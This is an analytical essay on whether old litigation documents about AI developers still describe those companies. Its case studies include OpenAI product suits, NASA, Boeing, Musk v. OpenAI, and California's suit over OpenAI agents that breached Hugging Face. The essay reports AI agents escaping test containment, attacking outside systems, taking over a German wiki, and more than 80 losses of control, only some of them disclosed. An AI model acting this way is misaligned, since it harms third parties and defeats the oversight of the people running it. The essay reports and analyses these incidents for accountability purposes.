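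OpenAI's release notes show a less stable product. The company updated GPT-4o at least six times between August 2024 and April 2025, and reversed the last update after four days because it had made the model overly agreeable, one of the defects the plaintiffs allege. A test report from May 2024 would describe a noticeably different model from the one people were using a year later, and a report on the reversed update would cover only a few days of use. Readers of such a report need the version's date as well as the model's name.

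OpenAI has also rewritten some of its rules for the behaviour in dispute. In October 2025 it updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, by expanding the section on users who show signs of delusion or mania and adding one that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. In December it added principles for users under 18. If the plaintiffs obtain a version from early 2025, it will not include these changes, but it could still show what the company had considered at the time.

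#### Where the claim about rushed testing came from

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o without reasonable safety testing. The Raines also allege that the company squeezed months of planned testing into one week to launch before a rival. They cannot have learned this through discovery, which had not started when they sued.

Their account closely matches a *Washington Post* report from July 2024, two months after the launch, in which OpenAI employees described pressure to finish the safety tests within a week. A company spokeswoman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The public learned of the allegation from journalists more than a year before the first lawsuit. A complaint that repeats the allegation adds no new evidence, though readers may take a court filing as confirmation.

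National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will use discovery to ask for internal safety evaluations, records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), communications about launch plans, and documents about known risks. These would show what staff planned to test, what they dropped and who approved the launch. By 2029 the test scores would be of little use for assessing OpenAI's latest model, but the record of who could overrule the testers might still be relevant if the company still makes decisions that way.

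### When documents about an older model still matter

Companies keep selling older models, so a replaced model can still matter, contrary to the objection from delay. In December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 models as active, including Claude Opus 4.6, which five newer leading models had already overtaken. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host. A hospital or bank might therefore be using a model that its developer replaced several generations ago, and a disclosure about that model would be directly relevant to that institution.

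This helps only if the disclosure arrives fairly soon. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 after 12 months, Claude Opus 4 after about 13, and Claude Haiku 3, a small model, after about 25. GPT-4o has lasted longer, but its last versions will leave the API 32 months after the original launch. That is still shorter than the federal median of 34.8 months from filing to trial, so a suit filed on the day of a model's release would typically reach a jury after the model had been retired.

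Developers can keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* confirms that the company has committed to preserving the weights of its public models, including Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. If a lawsuit revealed a hidden flaw years later, the company could run the old model and test it alongside the current one. A regulator might ask for that comparison, which would be more informative than the document that revealed the flaw.

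Another reason not to discard old findings is that abilities spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities around March or April 2027. A document that reached officials before then could give them warning of abilities that anyone would soon be able to use without the original developer's safeguards or monitoring.

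A document that arrived after three years would be too late to give that warning. It could still help explain what people can do with models they downloaded earlier, because a developer cannot recall published weights. But it would be little help in understanding how an open-weight model behaves, since a different company would have trained it. The spread of open-weight models therefore keeps facts about what a model can do useful for longer, but does not do the same for facts about how one company's model treats its users.

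Successive models from one company also share parts. OpenAI checks each new model against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that testers found in earlier models. OpenAI says its protections for GPT-6 Astra built on earlier ones. Some features belong to the product as much as to the model. The plaintiffs in San Francisco object to ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its human-like manner and its constant availability, and changing the model does not necessarily remove any of these.

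A part shared by the old and new models can still perform very differently after an upgrade, as when refusals rose from 59% to 91.5%. If a lawsuit reveals a flaw in a monitoring system or a set of training data, officials should first ask the company whether the current model still uses that system or data. The company can usually answer much faster than a court can obtain new documents. If the current model does still use it, testers can look for the same flaw there.

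## How to tell which old documents still describe the company

Before using an old disclosure to judge a current model, an official has to work out which of the facts in it still hold.

Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, illustrate the problem with a surgeon who injures a patient. If the patient's lawsuit reveals that the surgeon's hands have become shaky, other patients have good reason to avoid her, because that kind of decline is hard to reverse. They have much less reason to avoid her if it reveals that her eyesight had deteriorated but she has since had laser surgery. The same goes for a clinic that has replaced a faulty protocol with a better one. The verdict depends on what happened at the time of the injury, but patients want to know how the surgeon or clinic will perform in future. An official judging an AI developer is in much the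 same position as the patients.

### Sorting a document in four steps

Suppose a lawsuit discloses a two-year-old email from a safety manager at an AI developer. She writes that the model gave harmful answers in 12% of the self-harm tests, that her team had one week to run tests it had planned to run over six weeks, and that a vice-president approved the launch over her objection.

1. Split the document into separate claims. The 12% failure rate is model-specific information. The shortened testing and the overruled objection are company-level information. An official who sorted the email as a whole would either discard it as outdated or trust a failure rate that no longer applies.

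2. Check whether the conditions behind each company-level claim still hold. Is the vice-president still there, and can whoever holds that job still approve a launch alone? Do investors, bonuses or rivals still push the company toward fixed launch dates? How many people work on testing, and how much time do they get? Does the approval process still exist, on paper and in practice? An official can find some of the answers in published safety frameworks and securities filings, and can ask the company for the rest.

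3. Compare the claim with what the company did later. The best comparison is a later launch with a known test schedule. If the testers lost most of their time again, the email probably describes a habit. If the company delayed a launch to let them finish, it may describe one bad week. A new written policy is weaker evidence than either, because a company can adopt a policy without following it.

4. Find out who selected the document and what they left out. A plaintiff's lawyer looks for the worst email in the file, and the company's lawyer looks for the most reassuring one. The official should ask for the rest of the thread and for records of launches that went smoothly. If other teams got all the testing time they wanted that year, the email is weaker evidence about the company as a whole.

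A company-level claim that holds up at every step is evidence about the company today. Most claims will get no further than step 2 or 3 because the official doesn't have the answers yet, but the official can still turn them into questions for the company. Asking "How long did testers have before your latest launch, and who could have delayed it?" will usually get a more recent answer than any court can supply. The email alone would be enough reason to ask for a current model's test schedule before deciding whether to block it, but not enough to justify blocking it.

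Claims about an old model usually matter only if people still use it or if it had a dangerous ability that its successors probably share.

### NASA after Challenger

The procedure is worth the effort only if facts about a company outlast its models. Much depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk. NASA is an unusually well-documented test case because two official inquiries examined its space shuttle programme 17 years apart.

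The shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket joint had failed, and that NASA had kept flying despite earlier damage to the seals. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing seven more people, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), dangerous aspects of NASA's culture that the Rogers Commission had identified "remained unchanged".

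The Board reached this conclusion by comparing how NASA had handled the two defects. In both cases, the damage violated the shuttle's design requirements, but engineers decided after the first incident that the design could tolerate it. That decision became a precedent, and later damage counted as normal even as it got worse. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier losses of the same foam and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. Before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's flight, managers expected worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

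The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of defects the normalisation of deviance. She largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Her earlier book about Challenger used the same idea, so she may have been quick to recognise it in Columbia. But the Board didn't depend on her theory alone, as its investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 formal interviews.

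NASA reformed after Challenger, but the Board found that management had undone those changes over time. Under pressure to cut costs, NASA gave contractors more work, reduced the staff who oversaw them, and cut its own safety personnel. One reform created a category called "in-family" for problems within NASA's past experience, so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. It may have backfired, because foam strikes went into that category and got less attention.

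In step 2 of the procedure, incentives and budgets deserve more weight than changes in personnel. NASA's administrators changed between the accidents, as did Congress and the White House, but its budget limits and launch pressure stayed much the same. The Board warned that retirements, resignations and transfers alone would not solve the problem.

Some of NASA's habits had changed between the two accidents. Before Challenger, booster engineers left a trail of increasingly worried memos, but the Board found no such trail about foam. Thirty-four people decided whether to launch Challenger in one evening's teleconference, whereas engineers at several NASA centres spontaneously formed groups to study the foam strike on Columbia. Somebody who relied on the Challenger records in 2003 would have been right to expect schedule pressure and a weak safety office. But if they had looked for worried memos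 as a sign of danger, they would have found few and might have felt reassured.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing's internal messages became public mainly through Congress and regulators, so they provide little evidence about the speed of lawsuits. But they can be used to compare what old documents suggested with what a later inquiry found.

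In October 2019 the public saw messages that a Boeing pilot had written in 2016. Levin (2019) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received another batch that December, on the day Boeing ousted its chief executive. Boeing published more than 100 pages in January 2020, and the oldest messages dated from 2013, according to Travel Weekly. One company pilot wrote in 2016 that the plane was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". *Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys* (Johnsson and Beene, 2020) describes other messages in which employees discussed problems with flight simulators and tried to avoid closer scrutiny from regulators.

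These messages were poor evidence about Boeing as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that all the documents released that January came from one group, which got the simulators approved and determined how much training pilots would need. One man, the 737's chief technical pilot, wrote many of them, sometimes late at night while drinking. A careful reader in 2020 could have concluded that this group had a serious problem, but not that the rest of the company shared it.

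Congress ordered a broader review that year. An expert panel examined Boeing's safety culture and the arrangement that lets Boeing employees do some of the work of certifying planes on the FAA's behalf. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at six sites. The FAA published the findings in February 2024 as the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and interviewees questioned whether they could report problems without retaliation. It also found that Boeing paid too little attention to how people interact with the aircraft (human factors) and that pilots had too little input into design.

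The last finding concerns a subject close to that of the old messages, which makes them look more representative than they did in 2020. But the panel had no comparable survey from 2016, and Congress had not asked it to investigate particular accidents. It could show that related problems existed in 2024, but not that they had continued without a break.

The panel also found that Boeing had reorganised the management of the employees who do the FAA's work, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against them. Managers could still do so through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. A 2016 document about pressure on these employees would therefore have been partly out of date.

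The panel's work also shows why step 2 covers practice as well as written procedures. Boeing's safety management procedures matched international and FAA frameworks, but the panel found that they were so complex and changed so often that they confused employees. Senator Maria Cantwell noted at a hearing on the report that Boeing had been required to adopt a safety management system since a 2015 settlement with the FAA (Cantwell (2024)). An official who had read only the procedures in 2024 would have had too favourable a view of how Boeing managed safety.

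Boeing told CNN that it had taken important steps but that there was "more work to do" (6abc, *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). The panel's findings are now almost three years old, so anyone citing them about Boeing today should first apply the same four steps.

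### Organisations that do change

The NASA and Boeing cases probably make bad habits look more durable than they are. The Columbia Board could compare two accidents only because NASA had a second one. An organisation that fixes its culture after a disaster seldom gets another inquiry on that scale, so nobody documents its success as thoroughly.

The US Navy probably reformed successfully after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It created a programme called SUBSAFE, which requires documented proof of the quality of work on the parts that keep water out, and it has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since. A 1962 memo about careless inspections would have been a poor guide to the Navy's submarines a decade later.

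A clean record is weaker evidence when it covers a shorter period. NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after the Columbia disaster without losing a crew, but it had flown 87 between the Challenger and Columbia disasters without a major incident.

The psychologist James Reason, whose model of safety culture the Boeing panel used, argued that a bad accident can produce dramatic conversions to the "safety faith" that are often short-lived, and that a safety culture grows gradually out of practical measures. The Columbia Board similarly had no confidence, Warwick reported, that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years if NASA relied only on renewed vigilance, so it also wanted an independent engineering authority. An official should therefore expect less from a promise made just after a scandal than from a reform that gives independent people the power to stop a launch, and should check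 either one again within a few years.

AI developers may change faster than NASA did because they grow quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand by 2025, so most of its 2025 staff joined after that November. In 2024 it also dissolved two teams that worked on long-term safety. A document about who did what at OpenAI can go out of date within a year. Competition with other developers has lasted much longer, so a document showing how managers responded to it will probably still be useful after the people named in it have left.

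### Hindsight in old emails

Once a reader knows that somebody was hurt, every earlier warning looks obvious. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, likened flying the shuttle with known defects to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison was possible only in hindsight. NASA's staff judged one launch at a time, and several trouble-free flights followed each damaged one. The Board wrote that, taken singly, "each decision seemed correct".

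A reader can judge how much weight to give a warning by checking how many similar warnings the company received and how many came to nothing. An objection before a harmful launch reveals little if the safety team objects to every launch, but it is much more alarming if the team has objected only once in three years.

Some decisions, however, can be faulted without hindsight. Foam had repeatedly come off the shuttle's fuel tank, yet NASA never tested what that foam would do to the front edge of a wing. Anyone could have criticised that omission before Columbia launched. Likewise, an official can judge a cut in testing from six weeks to one by asking what the company knew at the time and what it could have checked, whether or not the model later hurt anybody.

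### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has made public an unusual amount of a frontier developer's internal communications. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

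The case moved quickly. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the suit was pending, but she offered an early trial. It opened in Oakland in April 2026, less than 21 months after Musk filed in federal court, compared with a recent district median of 29.9 months. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission. Officials can use the testimony as sworn evidence, but no verdict has confirmed it.

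Much of the material came out before the trial. The Verge reported that discovery had produced executives' emails, entries from Brockman's diary, and texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune (2026) quoted texts from February 2023 in which Altman called Musk his hero and complained about Musk's public attacks. The exhibits released during the trial included a June 2015 email in which Altman set out a five-part plan for the future lab. Witnesses also testified for hours about 2017, when the founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that Musk would have appointed four of the subsidiary's twelve directors, while Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would have had one seat each.

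Safety came up less often. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI until 2024 on preparing for highly capable AI. She said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because she wanted safety processes that people could be sure the company was following. She also said that OpenAI had shifted from research toward products. Under cross-examination she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company.

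| Evidence | Age at trial | Public before the trial? | Still in place in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan for the lab, June 2015 | Almost 11 years | Yes, in a 2024 court filing | No. OpenAI has changed its structure twice |
| Talks about a for-profit arm, 2017 | About 9 years | Yes. OpenAI published emails about them in 2024 | No. Musk has left, and the nonprofit now controls a public benefit corporation |
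| GPT-4 release in India, late 2022 | About 3.5 years | Yes, in press reports from June 2024 | Unclear. OpenAI also has an internal safety review group |
| Altman and Musk's texts, February 2023 | About 3 years | Yes, in pretrial documents | They describe no process |
| Former colleagues' doubts about Altman's honesty, mostly 2022–2023 | About 3 years | Largely, through interviews and a 2025 deposition | Altman still ran the company, but most of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 had left |
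| Campbell's account of the shift to products, 2021–2024 | 2 to 5 years | In outline | Her team no longer exists, but the commercial pressure does |

For somebody deciding about a current model, the first two rows are only of historical interest. The India release is the most useful item, even though GPT-4 is long out of date. The *New York Times* reported it in June 2024, based on a former employee's account, and Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it. Almost two years later, the trial added sworn testimony from a second former employee.

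The claim about the company itself is that a business partner could release an OpenAI model before the safety review. OpenAI and Microsoft have since renegotiated their partnership, and the safety framework OpenAI revised in 2025 assigns an internal advisory group to review dangerous capabilities and safeguards. There is little evidence of later conduct. One of the ChatGPT suits, cited by Ramakrishnan, alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o through the joint board in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short, but no court has tested that allegation. An official could ask both companies whether a partner can now deploy a model before OpenAI finishes its review, and whether any partner has done so since 2022.

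The doubts about Altman's honesty are harder to sort. They concern a person who was still in charge, so they pass part of step 2. But Musk's lawyers chose the testimony to damage him, and it came from people who had left OpenAI after conflicts over his leadership, including Sutskever, the former technology chief Mira Murati and the former director Helen Toner. An official could reasonably ask OpenAI, like any developer, for documents to support its assurances.

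Neither side was trying to give a full account of AI safety. The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reported that the judge had warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about it. Nobody brought up the racist posts and sexual images produced by Musk's chatbot, Grok, in the trial's first week. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be waiting to raise them, or avoiding them because the law on chatbots' behaviour was unclear. The public learned from Campbell's testimony that one release skipped a review, but not how many others went through it properly. California's 2026 suit against OpenAI might produce newer records, but the state's lawyers will also select what helps their case.

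### Which lawsuits bring out company-level information

The legal claims in a case determine which documents the lawyers look for. Musk's claims depended on old promises, so his lawyers collected old emails about money and control. An injury suit needs different evidence. Jacob and Shapira argue that the amount of useful information depends on the liability rule.

In a negligence case, lawyers ask what the company knew, when it knew, whether it could have prevented the harm, and how its precautions compared with those of its peers. Under strict liability, they mainly ask what damage occurred and whether the company caused it, so outsiders learn that something went wrong but not whether the company is likely to let it happen again. Internal documents are also harder for plaintiffs to get, because the company can more easily object that they are irrelevant.

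Jacob and Shapira admit that their evidence for the benefits is only suggestive. Some physicians' organisations, for example, have lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability, which would make it easier for injured patients to win. Their explanation is that insurers pay the damages, while doctors' reputations suffer when a lawsuit exposes their mistakes. Jacob and Shapira also cite an Israeli study in which malpractice settlements exceeded the sums paid in final verdicts for the same accidents. They think the defendants paid more to avoid a public finding of negligence, though the defendants may instead have overestimated what a court would award.

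Fluet and Mungan's *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* uses a mathematical model to reach a compatible conclusion, that the prospect of reputational damage weakens the case for strict liability when courts do not usually find defendants liable. The model supports the logic of the argument, but it cannot show how much more the public would learn from real AI cases.

The rules differ less in practice than in theory. For example, product liability suits over a faulty design or a missing warning often examine the manufacturer's choices. Even an accident record alone can be informative, since a driver with ten crashes is probably a worse risk than one with none. Private suits may also add little where an official investigator already publishes a detailed account, as usually happens after a plane crash. The strongest evidence about NASA and Boeing came from official inquiries that could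 interview staff. The US has no such standing investigator for frontier AI, so the choice of liability rule matters more there.

Ramakrishnan also favours negligence, but he wants courts to make it easier to prove. If a chatbot actively encouraged a user to commit suicide, for example, he would let a jury infer negligence from that behaviour without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. On Jacob and Shapira's theory, this would reduce disclosure, because the user's family would have less need to investigate how the company had tested the chatbot.

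He accepts that the argument has force, but thinks it is arguably wrong to make a person with a strong claim bear extra cost and uncertainty so that others can learn more. He also expects plaintiffs to look for evidence of fault anyway, because it can bring them more money. Punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and in practice so do awards for pain and suffering. As an example, he points to the claims of rushed testing in the first suits against OpenAI.

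Jacob and Shapira concede part of this when they say that the prospect of punitive damages leads plaintiffs to seek such evidence under strict liability too. So the disagreement is about how much an easier rule would reduce disclosure. The early suits are weak evidence on that question. The Raines pleaded negligence alongside strict liability, so they had reason to allege fault anyway, and the claim about rushed testing had appeared in the press before anyone sued. The suits show that plaintiffs want evidence about the company's conduct, but not that they would still obtain it if they could win without it.

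An easier liability rule could also change when cases settle. A company with less chance of winning might pay sooner, before it had handed over many documents. But more families might sue, making it harder to settle every case before then. An official looking for company-level information should therefore watch the suits that seek punitive damages and have many plaintiffs, whatever the liability rule.

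## Which legal routes bring out documents sooner

Officials have faster ways than an ordinary injury suit to get a company's records, or to benefit when somebody else gets them. The table shows how these routes generally work in the United States, though details vary by state and judge.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Who reads the documents | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative subpoena | State attorneys general and some regulators | The subject is within their powers, and the requests are relevant and specific | Investigators, unless they sue or publish | About a month if the company cooperates |
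| Expedited discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | Good cause for not waiting | The other side's lawyers | Days or weeks after the judge's order |
| Injunction hearing | Anybody entitled to sue | They will probably win, and waiting would do harm | The public, apart from sealed exhibits | Days to months |
| Fast-tracked trial | Either side, if the judge agrees | The case cannot wait its turn | The public, apart from sealed exhibits | Three months to two years |
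| Shareholder's demand for records | Shareholders | A proper purpose, with some evidence if they suspect wrongdoing | The shareholder, usually in confidence | Weeks, or many months if the company refuses |

Subpoenas, expedited discovery and shareholders' demands can shorten the discovery stage (D) without shortening the wait for publication (U). That wait matters less when the person reading the documents is also the one who has to make a decision.

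### Investigative subpoenas

An attorney general can send an investigative subpoena before suing and without an injured client, so there is no wait for a ruling on dismissal (M). Courts generally enforce the subpoena if the office has authority over the subject and the requests are relevant and not too vague. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that federal agencies may investigate just to make sure a company is obeying the law.

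*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, is a good example of what such an office can ask for. Alabama sent it to OpenAI on August 20, 2026, a month after the company announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had 25 days to answer 16 requests. Alabama wanted the names of all employees who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing, records of any other intrusion by an OpenAI model, and the policies meant to keep tests safe. Whoever compiled the answers had to swear that the search was diligent and complete.

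An official can subpoena company-level information from the start, while an injury lawyer might need two years of litigation to reach the same point. But the company can object, negotiate or answer incompletely, and the official then has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. In April 2016, Massachusetts demanded ExxonMobil's records on climate change. The company fought the demand, the state's highest court upheld it two years later, and the state did not sue until October 2019.

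The public usually sees little of what state investigators obtain. Alabama published its questions, but the answers go to its investigators. California makes it a crime for investigators to reveal private records obtained this way, with exceptions that include court proceedings. An investigation itself can also stay quiet. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* saw a subpoena that New York had sent to OpenAI as part of an inquiry by several states. According to TRT World's summary, the subpoena covered user engagement, health data, minors and the tendency of models to flatter users. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a dozen attorneys general had not replied to questions about the inquiry.

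This material reaches the public mainly through complaints, and a complaint's value depends on how much the office collected before it sued. In the social media cases, state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021 and sued Meta 23 months later, with a complaint full of Meta's internal figures. California sued OpenAI 47 days after its subpoena.

### California v. OpenAI

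Day 0 in this chronology is the day OpenAI announced the break-in. The attack took place earlier in July and lasted about two and a half days.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | July 21 | OpenAI announces the break-in |
| 3 | July 24 | Reuters reports, citing sources, that OpenAI did not notice for a week |
| 29 | By August 19 | Hugging Face has published a technical timeline |
| 30 | August 20 | Alabama issues its subpoena |
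| 36 | August 26 | OpenAI publishes a report on the incident |
| 45 | September 4 | Outside researchers reveal another incident, on a German wiki |
| 46 | September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges that it had not disclosed the wiki incident |
| 71 | September 30 | California serves its subpoena |
| 118 | November 16 | California sues |

In August, METR also published an independent investigation, and 15 states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI. According to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, the states told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe.

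California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had an advantage over most other attorneys general because he had approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, quotes him as saying his office had been involved "since the start". He announced a formal investigation in September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) confirms that the subpoena covered incidents involving any of OpenAI's models, so his investigators could ask about more than the Hugging Face hack.

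#### What the legal process added

Most of what the state alleges about the break-in was public before it sued. METR had reported that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and that the agents had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents in the complaint, involving the software repository RubyGems, the German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation. The press had already covered all three.

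The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, at least 50 incidents were missing from the company's public account, and outsiders learned of the higher figure from the lawsuit.

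The state learned little about what happened in the incidents. It says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. The number of incidents came out quickly because it is a single fact that a company can state in a letter. Internal emails and test logs would have taken longer to collect, and Bonta sued without waiting for them.

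The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. No court has made findings on any of them, but some are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | METR's report, repeated by the state | An independent finding, public before the suit |
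| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI | The company's own admission |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's account of what OpenAI told it | A reported admission, without the underlying records |
| OpenAI had disclosed only 27 incidents | The state | An allegation that outsiders can check against OpenAI's publications |
| OpenAI thwarted the investigation | The state | Disputed |
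| The attack was foreseeable | The state | An argument for the court to decide |
| OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety | The state | An inference that needs internal records to support it |

The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove concealment, because the two counts may use different definitions. An agent that briefly escaped a restriction inside OpenAI's own network is also a much less serious matter than one that entered another company's systems. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the incidents sound more alike than they may be. The wiki incident shows that OpenAI had left out at least one episode that outsiders considered worth reporting. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers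 found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the omission the next day, without a subpoena, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit. A spokesperson said that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a framework for finding and disclosing similar problems. The company complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that it said every major lab has identified, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The published reports support its claim to have been open about the Hugging Face incident. Its statement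 gives no alternative to the figures of 80 and 27.

For somebody judging a current OpenAI model, the count is company-level information about how OpenAI contains and monitors its tests. It easily passes the first step of the sorting procedure, but the second is harder to settle because OpenAI says it has since built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. The obvious question for the company is how many of the incidents happened after those changes. OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra by the time California sued, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after the suit.

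#### What happens to the case now

Bonta's fast route ended when he filed the suit. The case is now in San Francisco Superior Court, where the ChatGPT product liability suits spent months on hold. California's ordinary rules are fairly quick on paper. A plaintiff can demand documents ten days after serving the suit, and the defendant then has 30 days to respond. But OpenAI can contest the requests and seek dismissal, as it could in a private case.

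The remedies the state seeks may also affect how many documents come out. It wants an injunction, the return of money to people who lost it, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger total. The state's main objective is probably the injunction. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents the case that way, arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. If OpenAI agreed to acceptable terms, the state could settle without publishing any more records.

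### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Other states have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT does to its users, starting with Florida on June 1, 2026. Eight more followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

A state can sue a company without its lawyers having read the company's files. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings", but the office's *Complaint* (2026) relies on public statements and on information and belief, and its first footnote cites OpenAI's own web page about parental controls. Readers looking for new evidence in a state's complaint can check for dated quotations from internal records, which the states' 2023 complaint against Meta included. Without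 such quotations, a complaint mainly shows officials what the state intends to look for.

### Apple's suit and expedited discovery

In federal court, the parties normally cannot start discovery until they have met to plan it, but a judge can let one side start earlier for good cause. Judges in Northern California weigh the need for early documents against the burden of producing them. They consider how broad the requests are and whether the plaintiff needs the documents for a pending motion for an injunction.

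Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products and two OpenAI employees who used to work at Apple on July 10, 2026, accusing them of taking trade secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer hardware. On October 13, 95 days later, Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for expedited discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes the order in detail.

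The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five for material they had already collected. They had to hand over:

- copies of devices that their forensic experts had already made
- guides, scripts and presentations that OpenAI used to interview Apple employees for its hardware group
- one defendant's messages with another person since January 2026.

Apple could also question three people and a representative of the companies under oath. Davila refused Apple's request for all documents about OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, which he thought belonged in ordinary discovery. He postponed a decision on requests for "Apple Originated Information" because the term was too vague, and gave Apple five days to propose a better definition.

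The risk of losing evidence was central to the ruling. Apple argued that logs and other traces on the devices might disappear, and Davila called the concern "well-taken", as Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* also reports. The defendants deny that anyone deleted anything, and he did not decide whether anyone had. He conceded that even the narrower requests were broad and burdensome, but Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary list of the secrets at issue, which counted in its favour.

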